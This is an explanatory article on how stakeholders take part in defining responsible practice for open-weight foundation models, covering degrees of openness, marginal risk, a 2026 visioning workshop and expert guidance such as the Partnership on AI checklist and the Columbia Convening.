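# Stakeholder participation in defining responsible practice for open-weight foundation models

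## Open-weight models and the people affected by their release

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks, such as answering questions or writing software. Most people use these models through a company's website or app, but some developers also publish open-weight models, which are trained models released as files that anyone can download, run and change. Since 2022, researchers, companies, non-profit organisations and governments have used workshops, votes, surveys and citizens' assemblies to work out how to develop and release them responsibly. They try to involve stakeholders, meaning anyone who builds, deploys, uses, regulates or is affected by a model. A participatory process is a structured procedure through which people outside the development team shape a decision.

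### What a release puts into circulation

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them a little at a time to improve the predictions, so the finished weights hold what the model has learned. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro, the flagship model of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

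Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge. They can also fine-tune it (continue its training on their own examples) or compress it to fit a smaller machine, then share the altered copy. Fine-tuning can teach a model to use a hospital's vocabulary or to stop refusing dangerous requests. But few people own machines that can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters, so most who want to run it will have to rent computers or rely on a firm that has them.

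A company that keeps a model's weights private runs the model on its own servers and sends users only the answers, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The company can log what people ask, close an account, correct a fault overnight or withdraw the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* offered the model through the company's apps and API from 23 October 2026 and promised the full weights by 4 November. Until it released the weights, Moonshot could still have decided to withhold them. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A later, safer version does not replace the copies already on other people's machines.

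### Degrees of openness

A developer can publish a model's weights, code, training data, documentation and testing records, or release some of these and withhold the rest. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* therefore treats openness as a gradient and describes it component by component. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) explains that this detail matters because some firms market a system as "open" while withholding the parts that outsiders would need to examine or rebuild it, which critics call open-washing.

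Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro but not its training data. People who download the model can run and alter it, but they cannot check the data for private information or repeat the training.

Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the chip company NVIDIA, is more open. Along with the weights, NVIDIA published its training recipes, several new datasets and the practice environments it used for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. The technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), also breaks the training mixture down into 19 categories, the largest of which is filtered and synthetic web text. In the abstract, NVIDIA describes releasing "the training data" without qualification. But the researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, uses the Nemotron family as the prime example of an in-between case, because NVIDIA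 releases a good amount of the data but not all of it.

A fully open model is released with everything, including its training data. A current example is the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, which the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built with the Swiss national supercomputing centre and updated to version 1.5 in 2026. Its developers publish its data, code, weights and methods, and the principles they used to shape its behaviour. They report that they removed personal information from the training data and honoured website owners' requests to be left out of it. Outsiders can check these claims, whereas they would have to trust the developer of a weights-only model.

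Models released to the same degree can have different licences. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, uses the MIT licence, which lets people use, modify and sell a model freely. The licence of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Lambert does not consider licences with such conditions open source, even though anyone can download the weights, and he notes that courts have not tested many of the terms.

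The best-known attempt to define which AI systems count as open source is the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), published in 2024 by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the definition of open source software. Volunteers voted on each component as part of the process that produced it. The definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. It requires only "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data, not the full data, so a model can meet the definition without being fully open in the sense above. Most well-known releases do not meet even this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data information the definition asks for. The Group of Seven governments have their own labels, which give "Open Weights" a narrower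 meaning.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap depends on the date of measurement. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model is released. The measure also excludes unreleased models that companies use internally, so the leading laboratories may be further ahead.

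Mozilla estimated a similar lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The gap looks wider in computer security. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a separate index of hacking-related abilities from the research group Epoch AI and found that the top open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

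Fully open models are weaker than the best open-weight models, so the most capable models that anyone can download are ones whose training outsiders can inspect least. Apertus, a fully open model, passed four million downloads in its first year, but Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its ability to compete. Open-weight models are also still politically contested. According to Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, Washington debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

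### Benefits, risks and marginal risk

In 2023 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who were organising a workshop on the responsible release of open foundation models, warned that keeping models closed may give a few companies more economic power than any before them, while opening them may make misuse easier for bad actors. They thought that open models had a place, but added that "open doesn't mean a free for all".

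The arguments for release appeal to different groups. Scientists want to study and test models without a company's permission. Small firms and public bodies want tools that they can adapt and that a supplier cannot switch off. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on their phones without a signal. Lambert's list of reasons includes science, freedom and the fear of concentrated power, but also the commercial interest that large companies have in lowering the price of whatever their customers need alongside their own products. Smith and colleagues warn on similar grounds that a dominant firm can become more entrenched by releasing a model selectively and drawing free work from the community around it.

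The main argument against open-weight release is that no central party can enforce limits on a model once people can modify, repurpose and redistribute it. In *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web*, Ibrahim (2026) reports that models like Apertus could help defenders against faster and more autonomous attacks, but that criminals can exploit the same capabilities.

Criminals can also use closed models, search engines and the open models already in circulation. The question for a release is therefore what it adds, and the usual name for this is marginal risk:

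marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the weights − expected harm if it does not

The second term includes all the harm people could do anyway with closed models and existing tools. Smith and colleagues cite work that attributes many harms more to how capable and widely available a model is than to whether its weights are open. On that view, the difference is often small. But the owner of a closed model with the same abilities can watch for abuse and cut an attacker off.

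Constantin reports that before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not exceed what freely available models could already do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 85.7% for a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The release gave attackers little that they could not already download from DeepSeek, but its score was more than double the 33.3% of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released earlier.

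So the result depends heavily on the baseline, and here the developer chose the baseline, designed the test and reported the scores. The scores also measure ability rather than harm, which depends on how many people would use the model, for what, and how well their targets defend themselves. If every developer compares its model with the strongest one already available, each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of releases can add a great deal of risk in total even though no single one adds much.

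### Three separate questions

People who take part in discussions of "responsible open AI" may be answering any of three questions:

- What counts as open? This concerns labels and disclosure: which components a developer must publish, and under what licence, before it may call a model open.
- How should a model behave? This concerns what the model should refuse, how honest it should be and whose values it should reflect.
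- When and how should a developer release the weights? This concerns testing, timing, staged access and the conditions under which a developer should hold a model back.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows why it helps to keep these questions separate. A panel considering only the first would apply the OSI's definition, check for information about the training data as well as the weights, and decide whether Moonshot may call the model "open source". Its answer would be the same whether the model solved 81% of the hacking tasks or none. A second panel might decide that a model should never help anyone break into a computer. That would settle what Moonshot should aim for in training, but not whether it should release the weights, because fine-tuning could undo the result. A third panel might approve of twelve days of served access before the weights can be downloaded. That would not settle the label, and someone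 would still have to tell the panel which behaviour to look for during those twelve days.

The answers to these questions are related. Stricter disclosure makes a model's behaviour easier to check, and Mozilla argues that nobody can judge a model's safety from its weights alone, because the risk also depends on the safeguards, moderation and governance around it. These links are a reason to address the questions together in a policy, but not to treat a vote on one as a vote on another.

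### Who the stakeholders are, and why involve them

When the Open Source Initiative began to define open source AI, its board identified six kinds of stakeholder.

| Category | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System creator | Makes an AI system or a component for release under an open source licence | Machine-learning researcher |
| License creator | Writes or edits the licence, or works on compliance with it | Intellectual-property lawyer |
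| Regulator | Writes or edits the rules that govern licences and systems | Government policy-maker |
| Licensee | Seeks to study, use, modify or share the system | AI engineer, health researcher |
| End user | Consumes the system's output and does none of those things | Student who uses a chatbot to write a report |
| Subject | Feels the effects of a system without choosing to interact with it; advocates for such people also count | Person whose loan application fails, artist whose work is in the training data |

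The categories describe roles, and one person can hold several. The OSI wanted a definition that would work with licences, so two of the six categories depend on the licence, while a site that hosts the files or a criminal who ignores the terms does not clearly fit any category. The important categories for open-weight models are the licensee and the subject. Licensees can change a model after its creator releases it. Subjects have no contract with anyone and may not know that a model was involved.

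One reason to involve all six groups is legitimacy. No law obliged anyone to accept the OSI's definition, so it needed support from the people it concerned. The board required the text to have the backing of developers, deployers, end users and subjects. The OSI's partners also feared that European regulators would otherwise write their own definition without asking the community.

Another reason to involve the people affected is that developers need their knowledge. A company that serves a model from its own computers can at least see how people use it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how the copies are used, so it has to learn about harm from the people who run them or live with the results. Smith and colleagues give the simple example of users finding that the Chinese model DeepSeek would not talk about Tiananmen Square. Such reports help most before the release, since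 later ones can improve only the next version.

The third reason is power. Smith and colleagues distinguish the power to define openness, the power to build values into a model, and the power to decide what a developer opens, when and on what conditions. These correspond closely to the three questions above, and a few large companies now hold most of each kind of power. The Open Source Initiative described its co-design method as a way to "share knowledge and power", and acknowledged that it met resistance because technical experts and activists from richer countries had long held a disproportionate say over such decisions. How much power participants can gain over a model meant for almost every use is disputed, and some researchers argue that there is a limit.

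## How a visioning workshop works and what one produced

Participants in a visioning workshop describe a future they would like to live in, then work out the steps towards it. Organisations usually consult people later, once somebody has drafted a proposal. Smith and colleagues held a visioning workshop on openness in AI and published the participants' shared hopes and the conflicts between their proposals. They based the format partly on a method that is about sixty years old.

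### Future workshops

In the early 1960s, the journalist Robert Jungk objected that governments, armies and large firms had experts plan futures that suited them, while the people who would have to live in those futures had hardly any say. He began to experiment with meetings in which ordinary citizens worked out their own futures, according to *Future Workshops*, a short history by the Robert Jungk Bibliothek, a library. He and Norbert Müllert developed the experiments into a method, which they set out in a German book in 1981. Participedia's *Future Workshop*, an online encyclopedia entry on public participation, instead dates the method to the 1970s and recommends it particularly for oppressed and marginalised groups.

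A future workshop has three phases. In the critique phase, participants list what is wrong with the present. *Criticise your utopia* (2022), a manual from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, advises them to start from their own concerns. In the utopia phase, they imagine a future without those problems, which keeps the utopia tied to what bothers them. In the realisation phase, they look for specific steps that would lead there. For example, residents might complain that the last bus leaves at eight, imagine a town where nobody needs a car, and plan a trial of a night bus.

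Krzewińska and Dzimińska (2025), in *Evaluation of a university project using the future workshop method*, followed this order closely. They brought together 14 members of a project team for a critique session in June 2023 and for the utopia and implementation phases that December. Each meeting took about four and a half hours, and the team had time to run into more problems in the six months between them. Bayer, in *Transformative learning through Robert Jungk's "Future Workshop"*, compares the method with theories of how adults change their minds and finds that it has many of the elements needed for such change, since people question a problem, find new ways to see it and plan together what to do next.

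The move from utopia to action relies on backcasting, which means reasoning backwards from a chosen future to the actions that would bring it about. Forecasting instead projects present trends forward. Suppose a group wants every hospital to be able to check and adapt the AI model that reads its scans. Hospitals would need the model's weights and documentation, staff who understand them, and computers to run the model. Training courses and shared computing therefore have to come first, and the group can ask for them this year.

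Backcasting doesn't estimate how likely the chosen future is. Its results also depend on how precisely that future is described. The hospital example yields a short list of needs, but people can work back from a future of "shared prosperity" to opposite demands because it is compatible with almost any policy.

### Opening up and closing down

Much of the reasoning behind how Smith and colleagues ran their workshop comes from Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex. Stirling's *"Opening up" and "closing down"* (2008) separates appraisal (examining the options) from commitment (choosing among them). People doing an appraisal can close the decision down by recommending one course of action, or open it up by setting out several defensible courses and the values or assumptions that favour each.

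According to Stirling's earlier book chapter *Opening up or closing down?*, public participation and expert analysis can each open a decision up or close it down. A citizens' panel that delivers a single verdict closes the discussion down, as does a risk assessment that gives a single number. An analyst can open it up without any public participation by reporting how the number changes under different assumptions.

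Stirling's *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012) makes the clearest case against seeking consensus, in two main steps. The first is that people disagree about what the question is. Opponents and supporters of genetically modified crops dispute which harms matter, as well as how likely they are. Some worry about health, others about ecosystems, the livelihoods of small farmers or corporate control of seeds. Better data about probabilities cannot settle which of these concerns matters most, and work in rational choice theory has shown that no general procedure can guarantee a single best answer.

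The second step is that once a technology has a lead, it crowds out its rivals, as the QWERTY keyboard did, and the paths that the least powerful people prefer usually disappear first. Stirling concludes that a participation exercise that presses for consensus can help lock in a single path while seeming democratic. It would be better to map the alternatives and their political consequences. Somebody would still have to decide, but they would have to defend the decision as a political choice rather than present it as what the science requires.

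Both steps also apply to open-weight models. People who object to a release may worry about cyberattacks or the use of a community's data without its consent, while supporters may care most about the power of a few companies. The lock-in is also unusually strict once a developer publishes the weights.

Smith and colleagues cite Stirling, along with political theorists who argue that consensus-seeking discussion suppresses conflicting interests and minority views. When a group has to agree by a deadline, a lone objector is under pressure to give way, and the others are tempted to choose wording vague enough for everyone to accept. The organisers therefore designed their workshop not to seek consensus.

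### How the workshop ran

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the project as one of nine workshops, with up to $75,000 each, under a programme on responsible technology. The University of California, Berkeley, received the grant, and Mozilla gave additional support. Kellogg College's *Genevieve Smith awarded United States National Science Foundation (NSF) Award* describes the aim as bringing broader perspectives into the design of large open-source models, because their mostly for-profit creators currently make the key decisions. Smith and colleagues do not give the workshop's date or venue. They published the results at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, held in Montreal from 25 to 28 June 2026.

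Seventy-five people registered, most of them based in the United States and more than half from universities. The organisers sent them reading material in advance because some knew far more about the technology than others. The first day consisted of talks and panel discussions. On the second day, participants worked in groups of seven to nine, which the organisers had assigned beforehand to mix sectors and backgrounds. One group included people who joined online and used a virtual whiteboard.

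The same groups stayed together for three sessions:

1. In the visioning session, the organisers asked participants to imagine the world they wanted to live in ten years later, the values that would define it and the part AI might play in bringing it about.
2. In the action-planning session, the groups turned these visions into proposals for what to do.
3. In the research session, they listed open questions, gaps in knowledge and the methods that researchers would need.

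Each session followed a similar cycle. People brainstormed ideas on sticky notes, grouped related notes, worked out a theme for each cluster and reflected on the result as a group. The groups stayed the same all day, so members could build on earlier discussions without having to explain themselves again. But a group's early assumptions also carried through the day, with fewer chances for a newcomer to question them.

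Smith and colleagues report no separate critique session, so the groups started with the utopia. The talks on the first day may have raised plenty of problems, but these would have been the speakers' more than the participants'. The lack of a critique session probably made it easier to agree on a vision, because people who had just listed their grievances against each other's employers would have found it harder.

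After the event, the researchers collected photographs of the clustered notes, along with the facilitators' and groups' notes, and removed names. They then did a thematic analysis, a method in which researchers label each passage by topic, combine the labels into broader themes, and revise them as they go. They looked for recurring ideas, points where the groups converged, and tensions.

### The shared vision and eight areas of action

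The participants wanted a world in which everyone has the means to live a dignified and fulfilling life. Five themes ran through the groups' visions: social and economic justice, community and human connection, democratic governance, personal agency and environmental sustainability. Under agency, for example, people would know how, when and where others use their data, and could control it on their own terms. Under community, AI would strengthen relationships between people rather than replace them.

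Participants saw openness as a condition for this world. They described AI systems as digital commons, resources that a community looks after for collective benefit. Because publishing the weights would not be enough for that, they also wanted open data, software and infrastructure, and ways for people to contribute to decisions.

The proposals fell into eight areas. Smith and colleagues do not make clear whether the groups received these headings in advance or whether the researchers derived them from the notes.

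| Area | Example of a proposed action | Example of a question for research |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and degrees of openness | Compel companies by law to open their models, or at least to make them available for research and accountability | How can researchers measure degrees of openness? |
| Evaluation and standards | Agree shared standards for releasing models and datasets | Which tests capture effects on society as well as technical performance? |
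| Responsibility, safety and usefulness | Strengthen safeguards against misuse; favour smaller models | Which properties, such as privacy, can anyone guarantee once a model is open? |
| Governance and institutions | Give communities real power over decisions | Which forms of governance balance openness with accountability? |
| Inclusive design and communities | Invest in AI education and community-led development | How should open projects train and credit contributors? |
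| Infrastructure and resources | Build public computing facilities and "public option" AI systems | How far can compression reduce the hardware a model needs? |
| Funding and incentives | Set up stable pooled funds and pay contributors | Which ways of funding open AI last, and who bears the costs? |
| Applications and public good | Support open models for healthcare, climate research and public services | In which fields do open approaches work better than closed ones? |

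Much of this agenda concerns the conditions around a model, such as funding, access to computers, and the knowledge needed to take part. The list has a good deal on what counts as open and some proposals on release, but little on how a model should behave, such as which requests it should refuse. It also gives no capability or test score at which a developer should withhold the weights. The workshop format is part of the reason for these gaps. According to Smith and colleagues, groups sometimes left out technical detail so that everyone could follow, which frustrated some participants but led to broader discussion of values and governance.

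Some actions would need that detail before anyone could use them. For example, the governance proposals include ways to withdraw a model or make it "unlearn" something, but neither would affect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Four tensions

The groups agreed more about the vision than about what to do. Smith and colleagues describe four tensions, most of them found in the action-planning session. The researchers identified these mostly by finding proposals in the notes that would be difficult to carry out together, and few came from open arguments.

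**Openness as an end or as a means.** Some participants valued openness in itself and wanted to maximise it, while others valued it when it served another goal, such as equity. One group listed the advantages of open models and added "open = inclusive... open = unbiased", as though being open made a model inclusive and unbiased. In one proposal, participants warned against "imposing higher expectations (ethical, responsible) on open than [on] closed models", since extra duties could discourage people from contributing.

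The same tension led to two legal proposals, "Safe harbor for open developers" and "Liability regime that holds developers accountable for foreseeable harms". A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal claims, usually if they meet certain requirements. Smith and colleagues associate the safe harbour with openness as an end and the liability regime with openness as a means, and call the two proposals "seemingly contradictory".

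The two notes conflict only if the safe harbour is unconditional, and the notes are too short to specify whether it is. A legislature could protect developers who test and document their models before release, and hold the others liable for harms they should have foreseen. Wanting a safe harbour also doesn't necessarily mean valuing openness as an end in itself. Someone who values openness purely as a means of weakening large companies could want one too, because a small developer cannot afford the lawsuits. Finding out whether the writers disagreed would have required showing them both notes and asking.

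**Expanding openness or enabling meaningful access.** Some participants wanted developers to produce and release more open models and datasets. Others asked whether people could use them, and called for education, support and purpose-built systems under the slogan "small is beautiful". Releasing a model with trillions of parameters expands openness, but a clinic without a data centre gains little from it directly. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the two aims are compatible in principle. The dispute is about which to prioritise, because they compete for money and attention.

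**Mandatory or conditional openness.** Some participants wanted to make openness compulsory, while others wanted limits where it could do harm. One proposal called for open data from the "global majority" (people in Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich West) so that models would work for more people. Other participants warned that open data can let outsiders take material from communities and give nothing back, and that some cultural knowledge should stay closed. This is the hardest of the four to resolve by careful drafting, because a law either requires a developer to publish a given item or does not.

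The participants discussed whether a commons of open models would itself bring about collective control and inclusion, or whether the benefits depend on who builds, governs and uses the systems. They also discussed how open projects could become powerful enough to rival the closed laboratories while staying decentralised, and without copying the extractive habits they objected to. This would be difficult because training a large model requires a concentration of money and hardware, which works against decentralisation.

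The tensions over access and governance overlap considerably. Smith and colleagues introduce both as disagreements about whether openness alone is enough, in one case for people to be able to use a model and in the other for them to have power over it. Someone who values openness only as a means would probably take the same side on both. The four tensions may therefore reflect fewer than four independent disagreements, and the notes cannot show whether the same people agreed with each other each time.

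### From sharing power to a research question

Over the three sessions, the shared aim of redistributing power led to opposite demands. In the visioning session, participants hoped that AI would help redistribute power and that control over its development would become less centralised. By the action-planning session, they broadly agreed that openness was key to taking power away from the dominant companies. One group then wrote "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and, alongside it, "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities."

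Each demand follows from the aim. A duty to publish weakens a company whose position depends on secrecy. But if a company has trained a speech model on recordings of a small community's ceremonies, a law that forces it to publish the model and the recordings lets every other company use them too, and the community has even less control. The people who wrote the two notes may have been thinking of different owners, or may have meant one note as a rule and the other as an exception to it.

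A proposal on public procurement combined the two. Publicly funded systems would be open by default, with narrow exceptions where openness could endanger vulnerable groups. A government could almost adopt this as it stands, but it leaves out who would grant the exceptions, which have to be decided before a system is released. If the company grants them, it can cite the protection of others to keep its own secrets. If the community does, someone has to decide who speaks for it.

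In the research session, participants turned the conflict into research questions. The roadmap calls for ways to measure degrees of openness, research on how communities, companies and governments value openness, and studies of how organisations decide what to open. This work could show how many people want exceptions and whether existing exceptions protect anyone. It could not establish whether a community's refusal should override a general duty to publish, because that is a question about authority.

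### The case for and against leaving disagreement open

Smith and colleagues do not report a vote on the proposals, a ranking of them, or how many participants supported each one. They attribute actions to "one group" or "several" groups without giving the number of groups. Seventy-five people in groups of seven to nine would make nine or ten groups, so "several" could mean a third of the participants or most of them. Thirty people might have firmly believed in "compulsory" openness, or one person might have written the idea down and never defended it. A policymaker can therefore learn from the workshop which positions exist among people who work on these issues, but not how common they are.

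A visioning workshop is better than a questionnaire for finding the range of positions, because survey respondents mostly choose among answers that the designers thought of. A designer who saw the debate as open against closed might never have offered "closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities" as an answer. Smith and colleagues suggest large surveys as a next step, to measure how widely people share the tensions and priorities. They accept that their findings do not generalise statistically and that the choice of participants may have biased the results.

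The analysis depended heavily on the organisers. The researcher who led the coding had also helped lead the workshop's facilitation and sat on the steering committee. This person knew the context behind terse notes, which an outsider would have missed, but had also helped to choose the questions and had a scholarly interest in power and fairness, both prominent in the results. Smith and colleagues disclose all this. The lead researcher checked the interpretation with co-authors who had attended. They do not report having anyone uninvolved in the event code the notes, which would have shown whether an outsider finds the same four tensions.

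It is also unclear what the organisers expected. Smith and colleagues write that they intentionally designed the workshop not to pursue consensus, but they later write that they initially designed it "with the expectation of convergence". The project's early descriptions fit the later statement, since the grant's title referred to "a Vision for Responsibility", in the singular. Both statements can be true, because organisers can hope that people will converge without pushing them to. The variety of visions the workshop produced is more convincing if the organisers expected only one. If they set out to draw out differences, some of that variety is a product of the design.

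Smith and colleagues argue that plurality is itself "an empirical result", in reply to the complaint that the workshop settled nothing. On their account, participants consistently rejected the idea that a single technology or institution, such as one publicly governed model for everybody, would make open AI responsible. The groups still shared a direction, and their remaining conflicts were over values, which no technical design could remove. Smith and colleagues argue that it is better to record these conflicts than to force a premature agreement that hides them.

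The workshop shows that well-informed people who share a vision can still make conflicting proposals, which is a reason to doubt any company or government that presents its own version of responsible openness as the obvious one. It does not show whether the participants could have resolved these conflicts, because they were never asked to try. They might have merged the legal proposals into a conditional safe harbour after an hour of drafting, and the procurement proposal shows that they could find a compromise when they looked for one. They might never have resolved the conflict over compulsory openness. To find out which conflicts could be resolved, the organisers would have had to ask for an agreement and record who refused and why.

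Leaving the matter open also has a drawback that Smith and colleagues point out. Respectable values can justify many different degrees of openness, so a company can defend whichever degree suits it. The same workshop could be cited by a developer that withholds its training data for the sake of privacy and consent, and by one that publishes everything for the sake of freedom and transparency. Smith and colleagues propose making the plurality "explicit and governable", but they do not specify who would govern it. For now, the developer decides how open to be in most open-weight releases. Outsiders who want to hold it to a standard need a text they have agreed on, and producing one means accepting some of the pressure towards consensus that this workshop avoided.

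## Expert meetings that write shared guidance

The more common way to produce an agreed text is for organisers to choose a few dozen specialists from companies, universities and non-profit organisations and invite them to meet for a day or two. A small group prepares a background paper, everyone discusses it in themed sessions, and another small group, often including the same people, drafts the text over the following weeks or months.

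These small groups have a lot of influence because the background paper sets the headings for the discussion and the drafters decide which remarks become findings. The other participants may sign the text, comment on a draft or only appear in the acknowledgements, so it is worth checking what they agreed to in each case.

### From a discussion to a text

In September 2023, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models held the workshop that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had organised. Klyman's *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* describes a keynote by Joelle Pineau of Meta and three panels of four speakers each, on principles, practices and policy. The speakers disagreed on many points. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face called openness a requirement of responsible development, while William Isaac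 of Google DeepMind warned that releasing highly capable systems was "not costless". Peter Cihon of GitHub proposed that all open developers assess risks and document their models, with further duties only for those above some threshold.

The workshop produced no joint statement. The organisers wrote a policy brief themselves, published that December as Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023). They based it on lessons from the workshop and their work since, according to their post reprinted as The Digital Insider's *Are open foundation models more risky than closed ones?* The brief mainly argues that regulators should ask about marginal risk, and that the evidence for it was still quite limited. Daniel Ho of Stanford, who co-wrote the brief, had raised the question of marginal risk on the workshop's policy panel.

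Two months later, several of the organisers turned the question into a procedure. As Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, summarise it, an analyst should:

1. specify the threat;
2. assess the risk that exists without open models;
3. assess the existing defences;
4. present evidence of the marginal risk;
5. consider how hard it would be to defend against that risk;
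6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Moonshot's hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro would help with the fourth step, but they reveal little about the third or fifth.

### What the Partnership on AI asks of open releases

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with universities and civil society groups, published *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in 2023. More than 40 institutions took part in the process, according to the organization's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models*. The 22 guidelines range from scanning for new risks to measuring environmental impact. A developer enters the type of model and the type of release on a website and gets the practices that apply. More practices apply to more capable models and wider releases.

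Partnership on AI released the text in October 2023 and invited public comments until January 2024. It also published messages of support, including one in which a company called the guidance "one of the most comprehensive, nuanced and inclusive frameworks" for an open approach. Such praise does not commit a company to following all 22 guidelines.

The 2023 text recommends that developers of frontier models, the most advanced category, start with staged releases and restricted access until they have demonstrated adequate safeguards. It accepts open release from the start for less advanced models, with conditions. To work out these conditions in more detail, the Partnership on AI and GitHub held a workshop with 50 experts in April 2024. The Partnership then expanded the guidance to cover the people who adapt, host and build on a model as well as its original developer. The table gives the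 main requests from the Partnership's 2024 checklist for open releases and some difficulties that the checklist acknowledges.

| Who should act | What the checklist asks for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Filter the training data; test for misuse, including by fine-tuning the model to behave badly; let outsiders test it | Testers may not anticipate every misuse |
| Developer, at release | Provide documentation and safety tools; consider a licence that bans harmful uses | Usually only the rights holder can enforce a licence, and users may switch to a less restricted model |
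| Adapters and app developers | Add filters and tests suited to the particular use | The original developer cannot make them follow its advice |
| Hosting services | Act on reports of abuse; possibly review documentation before accepting a model | Prior review is awkward for projects that change constantly, and could turn a host into a publisher |

The checklist also includes a suggestion that developers test open models to a higher standard than closed ones, because developers can do less about an open model after release. A developer that skips the extra testing may have no later chance to correct a fault, though some participants in the visioning workshop had warned against holding open models to a higher standard.

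Monitoring is the weakest part of any guidance for open releases, because the developer cannot see what people do with downloaded weights. It can monitor its own hosted version, check publicly shared modified copies and collect incident reports, but these methods would miss a careful criminal. Watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated, have a similar weakness. For text, the software that runs the model has to add them, and a user can skip that step. The 2023 guidelines also include retiring models responsibly, which a developer can do only for the copies it controls.

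The categories have also become dated. Partnership on AI lists the ability to take actions in the world, or "agentic AI", among the traits of a frontier model, and many open-weight models can now do this. But the three checklists from November 2024 cover frontier models under restricted access, frontier models that a company uses internally, and less advanced models with open weights. None covers a frontier model with open weights, which is now the most disputed case.

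### A vocabulary instead of a standard

The first Columbia Convening, held on 29 February 2024, addressed what "open" means. Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 people from start-ups, larger companies, non-profit laboratories and civil society. A subgroup had written a background document that included a draft diagram of the parts of an AI system.

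Several texts followed, each by a smaller group. *Policy Readout* (Tiwari, 2024) summarised the discussion for policymakers, and three other people reviewed it. *Technical Readout* (Marda, 2024) did the same for the technical side, with four reviewers. Sixteen people signed the full proceedings that May and wrote that the paper reflected "many of" the participants' insights. They thanked the other participants for their contributions, which does not show that those participants endorsed every line.

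The framework in the proceedings has three layers. The bottom layer is infrastructure, such as chips and software libraries. The middle layer is the model, which consists of several kinds of datasets, code and weights. Weights, for example, include the finished ones, snapshots from the middle of training and compressed versions. The top layer is the product, with its interface and usage logs. Documentation, safeguards and licences can apply to any part of these layers.

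The detail is useful because people need different parts for different purposes. A hospital adapting a model to its own records needs the weights and ideally the fine-tuning code. A patient group checking whether those records were in the training data needs the data, or at least a good description of it. Marda notes that some benefits depend on having several parts together. For example, a researcher may need data, code and weights to reproduce a result.

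Basdevant and colleagues call the framework descriptive, meaning that it sets out what a developer could open without requiring any of it. Others can add requirements. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, for instance, sorts models into three classes by which components they include under open licences. At the time, the Open Source Initiative was drafting a definition that required some of the same components.

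This division of labour let people with incompatible views sign the same text. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) holds that a system is either open source or not, while other participants preferred a scale or a score. OSI's director, Stefano Maffulli, still co-authored the text, and OSI's *Exploring openness in AI* called the proceedings "a welcome addition" to OSI's work on a definition.

In 2026, the group published a successor, *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. François and the other co-authors again describe openness component by component and "intentionally do not present a definitive list of requirements", almost the same words they had used two years earlier. Mozilla presents this restraint as a strength because developers and regulators can weigh the trade-offs case by case.

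The idea that openness comes in degrees has spread further than the terminology. An OECD paper, *AI openness*, also describes degrees of openness and uses the idea of marginal risk. OpenUK, in its *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), considers component-by-component approaches probably better than a single definition, but still lists the meaning of open source AI as unresolved. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, accept that openness has many degrees but coin another name for the idea, "open spectrum AI".

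### Agreed points and open questions

A text can also separate what people agree on from what they still dispute. Basdevant and colleagues do this in an appendix, with four points of agreement:

- Access to the software code is not enough for anyone to inspect or reproduce a model.
- Open models save other people some of the cost of training and fine-tuning.
- Foundation models should be more culturally diverse.
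- Open weights do not necessarily make a model open source.

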